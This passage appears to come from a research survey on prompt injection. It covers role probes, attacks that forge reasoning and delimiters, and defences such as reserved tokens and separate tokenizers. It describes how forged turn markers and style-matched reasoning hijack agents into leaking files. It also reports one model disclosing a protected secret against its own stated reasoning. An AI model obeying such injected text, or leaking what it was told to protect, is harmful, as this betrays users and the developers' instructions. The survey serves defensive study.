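Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, consistently found stack-like attention. The difference may come from the number of counts a model would need. Counting each bracket type separately at each depth takes 2kD counts, which is 16 for Wen and colleagues' strings and 400 for Sharma and colleagues'. Models with 50 numbers per token can easily store 16 counts, but 400 are harder to fit in the 16 to 64 numbers per token that Sharma and colleagues' main models had, so looking up the opener may be easier to learn.

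Inspecting weights one matrix at a time is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues proved that, for any one matrix chosen in advance, deleting weights from a large enough random transformer can produce two models that have the same weights in that matrix but compute different functions.

They also used their cancellation condition in training, by adding a penalty for any change in a model's predictions when a balanced string was placed in front of the input. Models trained this way did better on strings about 16 times longer than those in training.

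Pruning can also mislead by creating a mechanism the original model never used. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' method on language tasks and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit of about 30 parts for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". In another case, the original model attended strongly to a name, while the pruned circuit attended equally to every token.

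That second finding matters for the depth circuit because the circuit's central step is uniform attention. Drori set the removed parts to zero. Gao and colleagues used averages, which is less crude, but they accept that their method is also imperfect. The best evidence for the depth circuit is therefore that it correctly predicted two unusual errors, one of them confirmed in the complete model.

### Testing circuits by intervention

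Newer studies address these problems by changing a model's internal state and measuring the effect on its answers. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, cite Wen and colleagues' results as a reason to do this. They identify a five-stage bracket circuit in Pythia-1B, a general language model with a total of 144 heads and feed-forward blocks. To check that a component works through a particular quantity, such as depth, they remove the part of its output that carries that quantity and compare the effect with removing a random part of the same size.

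Pythia-1B predicted 59.5% of closing brackets correctly in strings with four bracket types, but that score understates its ability to match them. In 77% of its errors, it predicted an opening bracket, which was usually legal at that point. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

Another improvement is to vary which parts researchers disable. If they always disable everything outside a proposed circuit, the resulting errors can cancel out and make the circuit look complete. A commenter on Drori's post therefore suggests disabling random subsets, or subsets that an adversary chooses to make the circuit fail. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses adversarial sampling to study how a model closes an angle bracket. Even for a prompt of a few symbols, the resulting graph has 158 parts, and attention in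 three layers carries information forward from the opening bracket. In one case, the model shifted its probability to other closing delimiters, which suggests that it still represented that something was open but no longer represented which type of delimiter it was.

Interventions also show that a mechanism found in one model may not exist in another. *SMolLM* (2026) examines small models that write chemical formulas, in which brackets mark side branches. In the larger of two models, disabling one attention head raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points, and no other head had much effect. In the smaller model, several heads shared this role, and the most important one changed with the random starting point.

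A signal that accompanies correct behaviour may not cause it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that models with heads that track depth were more likely to apply the correct nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Disabling one kind of depth-tracking head made models follow the rule less, but disabling another made them follow it more. Role probes, which read from a model's activations what role it assigns to each token, may likewise detect a signal that doesn't cause the model's behaviour.

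## How models represent the role of a token

In theory, a single attention head can fetch the latest role tag, so a model could work out from the tags alone whose text it is processing. Ye and colleagues trained role probes to test whether models do this. In the four open models they examined, writing style mattered more than the tags.

### Training probes on tags alone

Ordinary conversations are poor training data for a role probe because the style of the text always matches its tags. User messages have user tags and sound like requests, while a model's reasoning has reasoning tags and sounds like someone thinking aloud. A probe trained on such text could score well by detecting only the style.

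Ye and colleagues removed this confound by putting identical text in different tags, so the probe couldn't use wording to identify the role. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from pretraining datasets and placed a separate copy of each in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. They also excluded the activations at the tags themselves, so the probe had to rely on how a tag changes the model's representation of the words inside it. Some chat templates place the answer after a block of reasoning, so the researchers added filler text to the other copies to prevent the probe from inferring the role from position.

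The probe learns a vector w(r) and a constant b(r) for each role r. If h is the activation at a token, the probability of role r is

P(r) = e^(w(r)·h + b(r)) / (the sum of the same expression over all roles)

*A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026) calls the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought". The researchers accepted a probe only if it was accurate on both held-out passages and real conversations, which its training data did not include. Every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer clearly separated reasoning. Most of the detailed experiments use OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which separated all the roles well.

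### When tags and style conflict

In one test, which used a conversation about growing tomatoes, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct tags and 83% with every tag deleted. When the researchers put the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning still had 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

They then took 200 real conversations and moved the users' messages into tool tags, which is where a request ends up when an attacker hides it in a web page. If tags determined the role, Userness would fall to about zero.

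| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The probe's formula shows how a probe trained only on tags can respond to style. Suppose an activation is roughly a sum of parts that come from the tag, the style and everything else. The probe then compares the user and tool roles as follows:

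log(P(user) / P(tool)) = (w(user) − w(tool)) · (tag part + style part + the rest) + constant

In training, the style part is the same in every copy, so it can't separate the copies. In real conversations, style varies, and it can outweigh the tag if it points strongly in the direction the probe uses. The table shows that style does outweigh the tag, although the tag still has some effect. In gpt-oss-20b, moving the text into tool tags raised the combined probability of all other roles from 0.3% to 12.4%. In gpt-oss-120b, it rose only from 11.8% to 14.8%.

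Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same thing, though they note in a footnote that they mean only that the two have overlapping projections. The model may therefore also store the true tag in another direction. A probe trained on text in which style and tag vary independently might find it, but the stored tag would offer protection only if the model acted on it.

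### From representation to behaviour

To connect these scores to behaviour, the researchers built an attack that adds forged reasoning to a harmful request. The forgery imitates the model's own style and concludes that the request is allowed. Six OpenAI models complied with about 60% of such requests, compared with 0% to 4% without the forgery. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models did not evaluate the argument as they would one from another source.

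Rewriting the forgeries in ordinary prose, while keeping the same argument, cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%. Replacing one two-word phrase cut success on that model from 61% to 42%. Newer closed models mostly resist this attack, but Ye and colleagues think this is because they treat anything that sounds like reasoning as suspect, including their own reasoning.

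In their other experiment, on ordinary prompt injection, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send out a private file. The researchers placed the same command in 212 different frames, some of which included a false statement that the text came from the user, a tool or the assistant. They measured the Userness of the command, excluding the text of the frame. Frames that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

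Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The link held when the researchers controlled for the role that the frame named. In their regression, each increase of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. All the attempts used one model, one command and ten web pages, so the exact rates may differ for other agents.

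### The system role and distance from the start

Position affects how the model represents the system role, much as style does for other roles. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's usual system prompt, with its correct tags, at token position 100. The prompt's text averaged about 5% "Systemness", roughly the same as the untagged text just before it, while untagged text at the very beginning came close to 100%. Systemness also fell quickly with position when the system prompt came first.

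Position is a more likely explanation for the 5% than context dilution, because the system tag was right next to the text it governed. A model whose system prompts always come first can learn "near the start" as a substitute for "in system tags". The probes could not have learned this substitute, because their training data had the same positions for every role.

This result comes from one model, and the researchers warn that companies train models on system prompts in very different ways. The probes were also trained on passages of only about 1,000 tokens. Position 100 is well within that range, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when 200,000 tokens of documents follow a system prompt.

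The scores help predict which instruction the model will follow. The researchers collected 160 prompts in which the system and user messages conflict, and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction. The ratio reached an AUROC of 0.74, meaning that 74% of the time, a randomly chosen case where the model followed the user's instruction received a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and prompt length in tokens gave 0.59.

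### Shortcuts learned in training

In an earlier study, *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show how such substitutes arise. They argue that a model can pass injection tests by memorising what attacks look like, since the attacks always appear in the user's message. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to resist such attacks, then inserted a sentence telling it to ignore its constraints. The tuned model refused 99.8% of requests when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message, where it should have had authority. The original model refused 100% and 74% respectively, so fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to role.

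To prevent memorisation, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples and used attacks only for testing. In each example, the system message sets a task, and the user message could be read as either material for the task or a separate request. For instance, the system message might ask whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user message might ask what would happen if humans could live forever. The correct response is to classify the question without answering it.

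The tuned model resisted many attacks, but it had learned to recognise system instructions partly by the type of task, so it might obey a user who asked for a grammar check, a task similar to those in the training data. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output hardly changed. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model resisted 96% of one set of attacks and 72% of another, up from 33% for each.

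The retrained model turned out to rely on closeness to the start. Putting general sentences, such as a reminder to be accurate, before the main system instruction made the model much more likely to obey the user's attack. In one simplified test, the model's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm after the main instruction. To check that distance was responsible, the researchers inserted meaningless tokens instead, and in another version changed only the position numbers that the model received. In both cases, the model treated the instruction less like a system instruction the farther it was from the start.

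Wang and colleagues argue that patching shortcuts one by one would never end, because a model can always learn a new one during training. They instead make the true boundary easier to detect by leaving a gap in the position numbers. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets position k + 1 + d instead of k + 1. Distances within each message stay the same, but every user token moves d positions further from every system token. The best gap was 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model resisted after training on the original examples, before the researchers added the swapped ones.

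| Attack set | Llama: standard training / trained delimiters / gap | Gemma: standard training / trained delimiters / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90 / 93 / 85 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86 / 89 / 94 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| TensorTrust extraction | 33 / 35 / 62 | 70 / 75 / 92 |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33 / 32 / 37 | 37 / 37 / 50 |

Training the vectors of the delimiter tokens made little difference. Adding a gap in the position numbers helped more and barely reduced performance on ordinary inputs, but for Llama it was less effective overall than adding swapped examples to the training data. Its clearest advantage was in countering the closeness shortcut. Models trained on swapped examples handled inserted sentences better if their position numbers also had a gap.

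The gap may help less in long documents. Attention in Llama and Gemma depends on the distance between tokens. A gap of 512 changes the distance between the last system token and the first user token from 1 to 513, but it changes the distance to a token 100,000 positions later by only half a percent. The researchers tested the gap with extra sentences in the system message, not with documents that long. A provenance embedding would avoid this problem because its signal doesn't depend on distance.

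### Does role confusion cause injection?

Userness is linked to successful attacks but may not cause them, because a style or frame could raise the probe's score and separately make the model more compliant. In August 2026, Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, published a replication on LessWrong that tried to distinguish these explanations. He found effects in the same direction as the originals in gpt-oss-20b, then changed the model's activations while keeping the text the same.

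The replication used 16 harmful questions, each with a forgery in the model's reasoning style and another in plain prose. Adding the probe's reasoning direction to the activations raised CoTness but hardly changed how often the forgeries succeeded. At the same CoTness of about 93%, the plain forgeries succeeded 25% of the time and the styled ones 75%. This is not evidence against role confusion, because a control run by Mogford showed that the method was too weak to test the role direction. He steered the model along the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should have changed its behaviour if the method worked. Success fell only from 25% to 19% for plain forgeries and from 75% to 62% for styled ones, a difference of one question and two questions respectively.

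Mogford also tried a stronger intervention, replacing the activations of a styled forgery with those of its plain version. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. The experiment therefore does not show that the role part of the activations caused the drop.

He regards two other findings as weak evidence that the role signal accompanies a forgery's success without causing it. About 95% of the difference between styled and plain activations lay outside the probe's role directions, and among forgeries of the same style, CoTness no longer predicted success. The 95% figure is weak evidence because the role directions span only four dimensions of a space with thousands, so the 5% inside them is far more than four random directions would capture. The second finding is a better reason for doubt, but it comes from a very small sample.

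Charles Ye, who comments on the forum as charlescye, agreed that the probe's directions measure the model's role signal but do not cause it. His team's steering results had looked good at first but were not robust. He argues instead that mistaking the role causes the injection to succeed, whatever direction the model uses to represent the role. His argument borrows from instrumental variables, a method economists use when they can't control a cause directly.

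Suppose researchers want to know whether a training course raises wages. People who choose to attend may be more ambitious, so comparing them with everyone else is misleading. If a lottery decides who gets an invitation, and invited people attend 50 percentage points more often and earn $500 more on average, then the course adds an average of $1,000 to the wages of people who attended because they were invited. This estimate is valid only if the invitation affects wages through attendance alone.

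In the agent experiment, the frame around the command corresponds to the invitation, the role the model assigns to attendance, and compliance to wages. charlescye points out that compliance can't cause the Userness score, because the researchers measure the score before the model writes anything. A hidden common cause would have to vary with the real tags, respond to false claims about the source and influence compliance. He argues that anything with all these properties is the role itself or part of it. He concedes that the forged-reasoning experiment is weaker, because rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

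The argument assumes that the frame affects compliance only through the role that the model assigns. But a chat-like frame might also make the command stand out from the web page, for example. Some frames share a format but name different roles, which partly addresses this problem. In the regression, however, the odds of success at equal Userness were still about 4.4 times higher when the frame named the user than when it named a tool. Either Userness is an imperfect measure of the role that the model assigns, or the frame also affects compliance in some other way.

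In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report an intervention strong enough to change behaviour. They define role by whether the user wants a command carried out or only wants the text containing it summarised. Their probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separated these cases with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when quotation marks were paired with the opposite role from training. A classifier using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, did no better than guessing.

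The researchers gave Qwen requests for either the weather or a calculation, and replaced only the part of its activation that lay along the role direction. In layers 18 to 22, this changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases. In layers 8 to 16 it never did, although the role was already readable in some of those layers. But both requests were genuine user instructions, so they had the same role. The direction must therefore also carry information about which tool to use, and the result does not clearly show that role determines behaviour.

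Their tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter injected commands while using tools, are more informative. Removing the excess signal along the role direction left the attack success rate close to its starting value of 34.6%. The same kind of edit along a direction that separates hijacked runs from resisted ones lowered the rate to 21.2%. Unlike Mogford's steering, this method could change behaviour, yet applying it to the role direction had very little effect. This counts against treating a readable role direction as the model's control mechanism. It doesn't refute Ye's claim, which no longer depends on the probe's direction being the cause.

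Role scores also predict successful attacks on other models. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted the role probes to measure Systemness in newer Qwen and Gemma models. On Qwen, the score separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.82, and failed attacks from harmless prompts with 0.63. On Gemma, the figures were 0.80 and 0.76. A method that measures how far attention shifts from the user's task to the injected text did better on successful attacks, with an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma. How much a model draws on a passage may therefore predict its behaviour better than the role it assigns to the passage.

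### Misperceiving a role and disobeying it

A model may represent a command's source correctly and still obey the command, but this was rare in the agent experiment, where commands with the lowest Userness succeeded only 2% of the time. Attacks whose commands registered as highly user-like still failed 30% of the time. Something other than the source must have stopped those, such as how suspicious the request was.

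Models also sometimes identify a danger but fail to guard against it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues that examined 634 steps in which Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected it. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly identified the risk but took no defensive action.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) divides the handling of conflicting instructions into three stages. The model has to identify the relevant instructions, decide which ones apply given the rank of their sources, and produce a response that follows that decision. The paper uses the model's written reasoning to assign each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong.

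A model that misidentifies a role fails at determining which instructions apply, because it assigns an instruction the wrong source and therefore the wrong rank. This category of failure is broader than role confusion, since it also includes models that identify the source correctly but misapply the ranking. Strict disobedience occurs when a model correctly determines which instructions apply and then violates them. In one case, a system message contained a secret code and an instruction never to reveal it. When the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode, the model wrote in its reasoning that the response must not contain the secret code, then included it in the pseudocode.

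Kariyappa and Suh inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a conflicting user request to see how distance affects each stage. Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B's failures in short conversations were mostly wrong decisions about which instruction applied, but in longer ones it increasingly failed to mention the system instruction at all. Gemma-4-31B showed a similar shift, with fewer failures overall. When the conflict concerned protected information, Qwen's failures were still mostly wrong decisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by reaching the right decision and then not following it.

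These conflicts involve no impersonation, since the user's request is in user tags and reads like user text. They therefore test different weaknesses from those in Ye's attacks, and the two sets of results are compatible. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of a model's internal processing. The right source can appear in the reasoning while the activations still resemble those of another role, and nobody has yet compared reasoning and activations on the same failures.

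Ye and colleagues attribute the success of their attacks to misperception, and a further test gives this some support. In the LessWrong discussion of *A mechanistic explanation of prompt injection*, they reported adding a system prompt that warned models about forged reasoning. Attack success stayed at 96% for gpt-oss-20b and fell only from 97% to 92% for gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% for o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still failed to recognise the forgery.

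With ordinary conflicts, by contrast, a model can stop acting on information it still has. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B in a system message to answer only in English, and a user later asked for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one exchange in between, and never with eight. Yet when they asked it directly whether the latest request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it was almost always right at every length. A request for a reply in French doesn't prompt the model to check who is allowed to choose the language. CodeLlama likewise seemed to gather facts about the boxes only once a question called for them.

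## Genuine and forged delimiters in prompt formats

Genuine role tags often fail to determine how a model represents the text inside them, as the role probes showed. Attackers can also forge delimiters. If the port agent's email contains something that the model accepts as the end of the tool output, everything after it falls outside the untrusted scope. A prompt format therefore works only if attackers can't produce its delimiters and the model treats whatever lies between the genuine ones as data. The four common formats rely on different assumptions about what an attacker can write.

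| Format | How it marks untrusted text | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text delimiters | A fixed string at each end | The attacker won't write that string |
| Random delimiters | A new string at each end for every request | The attacker can't learn or guess the string in time |
| Repeated markers | A marker between the words, all the way through | The attacker can't write text that escapes the marking |
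| Reserved tokens | A special vocabulary entry at each boundary | The attacker's characters never turn into that entry |

### Plain-text delimiters

In 2023, a prompting course made in partnership with OpenAI taught developers to enclose user text in triple backticks, so that the model would summarise any instructions inside instead of following them. Willison (2023) pointed out in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* that an attacker can type the backticks too. An application can prevent that by removing them from the input, but this doesn't stop his second attack, which used no delimiters. It made the summary look finished and then set a new task, which the model carried out.

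*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) found that plain delimiters help little against a stronger version of the attack, which also copies the prompt's section headings. This attack succeeded 96% of the time against an undefended Llama-7B and 85% when triple quotation marks enclosed the data.

The choice of delimiter string makes some difference. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) compares 100 separators and finds that long ones with explicit labels such as "BEGIN" work best. Hines, Lopez and colleagues added delimiters and an explanation of them in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), which roughly halved the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo from about 60%. They still advise against the method because anyone who learns the prompt can copy its delimiters.

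### Random delimiters

Random delimiters are harder for an attacker to forge. Salesforce's developer guide *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* recommends generating a new sequence from a secure random source for every call to the model. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) uses markers that each contain 24 hexadecimal characters, which allows 16^24, or about 8 × 10^28, possibilities. An attacker with a billion guesses would have roughly one chance in 10^20 of finding the right one.

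An attacker is more likely to learn a random delimiter from a leak than to guess it. *MetaPI* (2026) describes a defence that creates one random delimiter per run, so an attacker cannot include it in text written before the run starts. But an agent can make many tool calls in one run. If it reveals the delimiter, for example in a public comment, an attacker could use it in text that the agent retrieves later in the same run.

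*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks on boundaries inside tool output, where trusted details sit next to text from an untrusted source. In an email record, for example, the sender's name sits next to the body. A parser treats an escaped quotation mark in the body as ordinary text, but a model may take it for the end of the field and then accept a false sender name. The paper's defence adds random strings to field names or to the identifiers of web page elements.

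In JSON records, this lowered attack success on five models from between 31% and 42% to at most 3%. On web pages, it lowered success from between 33% and 100% to zero when the attacker didn't know the random strings, but success was 60% to 100% when the attacker knew them. For three of the five models, that was higher than with no defence, perhaps because a matching random string makes a forgery more convincing. The method also needs named fields or identifiers, so it doesn't protect free text.

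### Markers repeated through the text

Spotlighting is Hines and colleagues' name for a family of methods that make untrusted text look different to the model. The simplest method puts delimiters around the text. In another, called datamarking, the software replaces every space in the untrusted text with a special character and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. The model then has evidence of the source throughout the text, so it doesn't have to keep track of the opening delimiter.

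On a summarisation task, datamarking lowered attack success on GPT-3.5-Turbo from about 50% to 3.1%. On question answering, the rate was 8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for GPT-4. The marks didn't reduce performance on four ordinary language benchmarks. However, the attacks were weak by current standards, as all 1,000 test documents contained variations on a request to reply with a single keyword. The models also date from 2023 or earlier.

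If marks replace spaces, an attacker can avoid them by writing without spaces. Hines and colleagues therefore suggest placing marks at random points between tokens and changing the mark for each request. A third method encodes the whole untrusted text, for instance in base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. This cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for question answering, but the model occasionally made decoding mistakes and did much worse on its ordinary tasks. GPT-4 handled the encoded text well. The encoding also has to prevent attackers from preparing text that it turns into a readable command, which they can do with a simple letter-substitution cipher.

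No marking of this kind is secure by itself. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that for any reversible marking, and any way a model might react to unmarked text, some possible model reacts to the marked text in the same way. Spotlighting therefore meets the second requirement only if the actual model has learned to ignore instructions in marked text, which the formal analysis can't show.

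### Reserved tokens and models trained on them

Early telephone networks sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices, so people could get free calls by whistling the right note. Hines et al. and Chen et al. both compare prompt injection to this weakness. Telephone companies fixed it by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Reserved tokens partly achieve the same separation. They travel in the same sequence as everything else, but the characters an attacker supplies should never turn into a reserved token.

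StruQ combines reserved tokens with a filter and special training. The filter repeatedly removes delimiter strings from the untrusted data until none remain. For training, Chen and colleagues left half of the examples unchanged. They added a second instruction to the data in a quarter of the examples, and added fake delimiters and a fake answer followed by a second instruction to the data in the remaining quarter. In every example, the correct response answered only the genuine instruction.

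| Attack | Llama-7B, undefended / StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended / StruQ |
|---|---|---|
| Fake answer with exact copies of the delimiters | 96% / 0% | 96% / 0% |
| The same with near copies, best result | 96% / 1% | 96% / 1% |
| Wording refined by another language model | 97% / 9% | 100% / 36% |
| Text found by a gradient search | 97% / 58% | 99% / 56% |

StruQ stopped forged delimiters, but the last two attacks, which don't need them, succeeded much more often. The reserved tokens contributed less to these results than the method's name might suggest. With the same training and filter, delimiters made of ordinary text also limited the best forgery to a 1% success rate.

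*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the learned vectors by leaving all of a model's weights unchanged and training only four new vectors, which mark the beginning and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data. Without a defence, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 74.5% of the time on one benchmark. The rate was 23.1% with all four vectors at the start of the prompt and 0.5% with them at the boundaries of the instruction and data.

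Attacks that imitated these delimiters in text succeeded at most 0.5% of the time on any of four models. The delimiters' effect therefore depends on vectors that ordinary text doesn't produce. But Zhao and colleagues trained the vectors on the same five imitation patterns they used in the test, and they didn't report a gradient search like the one that defeated StruQ.

### The same characters as different tokens

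Ordinary chat models also learn vectors for their role tags. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song et al., 2026) measured how much of a forged tag's effect comes from the learned vector and how much from the tag's spelling. In Qwen3, the marker that opens a turn is a single reserved token, but a tokenizer can also encode its twelve characters as six ordinary tokens. The text is identical in the request and in every log, and only the token IDs that reach the model differ.

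The experiments used InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls an attacker's tool after processing a manipulated tool result. Each result contained a forged end to the tool output and a forged system turn with the attacker's instruction. Splitting the markers into ordinary tokens adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, which could affect the model for unrelated reasons. As a control, the researchers kept the reserved tokens and added the same number of tokens by splitting ordinary words elsewhere in the tool output. They then calculated

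identity gap = success with reserved markers and extra tokens − success with split markers

The table gives success rates for 400 cases of each kind of attack. The plain-words version is the same injection with labels such as "System:" instead of the markers.

| Model | Attack | Reserved, with extra tokens | Split | Plain words | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful action | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
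| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful action | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful action | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |

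The extra tokens alone changed success by at most 1.7 percentage points, but splitting the markers lowered it by 39 to 66 points on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS. Llama was even less likely to follow an instruction behind split markers than one behind plain words. Putting the extra tokens right after the marker narrowed the gap on Llama, but it stayed above 40 points.

Qwen3-8B behaves differently because it recognises the forged turn from its spelling. Capitalising one letter in each split marker lowered success on harmful actions by 39 points, compared with less than 10 on the other model families. Reasoning seems to make this recognition possible. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the model's reasoning, success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved markers rose slightly, widening the gap between them from 8 points to 50. The 8-point gap also depends on which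 forged block is used. With two others, the gap was about zero and 19 points on Qwen, but 55 and 62 on Llama.

Deng and colleagues had earlier reported that splitting the markers made no difference on Qwen3-8B. They measured the probability of the attacker's tool call, which fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that tiny change on their own cases, but found that the same splitting lowered the attacker's actual success rate by 54 points. The earlier measurement forced the model to begin a tool call at once, and the probability was so close to its maximum that it could barely show an effect.

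### Authority in a learned vector

To test whether the vector was responsible, Zhan and colleagues kept every token in place and changed only the vectors at the forged markers. On Llama, harmful actions succeeded in 98.2% of cases with the original vectors. Substituting the average vector of the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker lowered the rate to 58.4%, but substituting the vector of an unrelated reserved token lowered it only to 96.1%. Llama therefore responds to a kind of vector, regardless of the marker's spelling or exact ID. The same substitutions had smaller effects on Qwen, which is consistent with its reliance on spelling.

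Chat training strengthens this response to reserved markers. The researchers compared three models before and after instruction tuning, using each model's raw scores for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. Before tuning, one model showed no preference for reserved markers and the other two favoured split ones. After tuning, all three preferred reserved markers. This is probably because reserved markers occur in chat training only at genuine boundaries, so a model can learn to treat their vectors as the start of a new turn.

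The gap is smaller in complete agent tasks. On AgentDojo, it was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. The forged template also succeeded less often there, which limits how large the gap can be.

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It tested five models on tasks such as classifying reviews, with the untrusted data in the user message. An injected instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time on its own, 92.8% when it followed a forged turn made of ordinary tokens, and 99.9% when the forged turn used reserved tokens. Imitating a boundary with ordinary tokens thus raised the success rate by 30.4 points, and reserved tokens added only another 7.1. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and in this one reserved tokens added just 0.3 points for that model.

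This is probably because Llama offered so little resistance. The text of a forged turn already succeeded 99.7% of the time, so the reserved tokens could add almost nothing. When Yang, Jang and Lim added one sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, the bare instruction succeeded only 4.1% of the time, but a forged turn succeeded 50.0% of the time with ordinary tokens and 98.3% with reserved tokens. Reserved tokens therefore help an attacker most when the model would otherwise resist.

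### Who controls the tokenizer

An attacker who can only write text can't choose token IDs directly, but many systems convert a marker's characters into the reserved token wherever they occur, including inside a tool result. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that encodes these strings as ordinary text. However, it applies only to tokens that a model's configuration declares special, and many configurations don't declare the markers around tool calls and tool results as special.

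Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option leaves tool or reasoning markers unprotected. Forgeries made only of such markers still did 9 to 20 points better when encoded as reserved tokens. In a separate audit of 256 tokenizers, Yang, Jang and Lim found that attackers could forge at least one marker in every tokenizer by default, and in 56.6% of them with the option switched on.

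Both teams propose encoding untrusted text separately, with a copy of the tokenizer that can't produce reserved tokens. This guarantees that the text can't turn into a genuine marker, and unlike a filter, it deletes nothing. When Yang, Jang and Lim asked models to copy, count or remove markers in a piece of text, accuracy was 8.5% with normal tokenization, 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers and 59.9% with the separate tokenizer. Harmless text without markers keeps the same tokens, as Zhan and colleagues confirmed on 545 tool outputs.

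Splitting forged markers secures the turn boundary, but it does not ensure that the model treats text according to that boundary. In the tests with a plain task instruction, splitting raised the average success rate of forged system turns from 46.9% to 68.0%, because the forged text then stayed inside the user's turn, where the models were more likely to follow it. An adaptive attacker can also find substitutes for the markers, made of ordinary tokens, that restore much of the success lost to splitting.

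### Forged authority and failed confinement

One reserved token can change what a model does, yet writing style often outweighs genuine role tags. These findings are compatible if the model adds up evidence from both tags and style. Suppose that user-like wording adds 3 to the log-odds that a passage comes from the user, a user tag adds 2, and a tool tag subtracts 2. The model would then assign the following probabilities to the user role.

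| Wording | After a genuine tool tag | After a forged user tag |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12% | 88% |
| Like a user's | 73% | 99% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the forged tag raises the probability by 76 percentage points when the wording is neutral, so tags clearly carry authority. Yet a genuine tool tag fails to confine text that sounds like a user, because the style outweighs the tag. An attacker can choose a tag and a style that support each other, while a developer needs the tag to outweigh any style the attacker might choose. This account remains a conjecture. Ye and colleagues measured how models represent roles, while Zhan and colleagues measured how models behave, mostly using different models.

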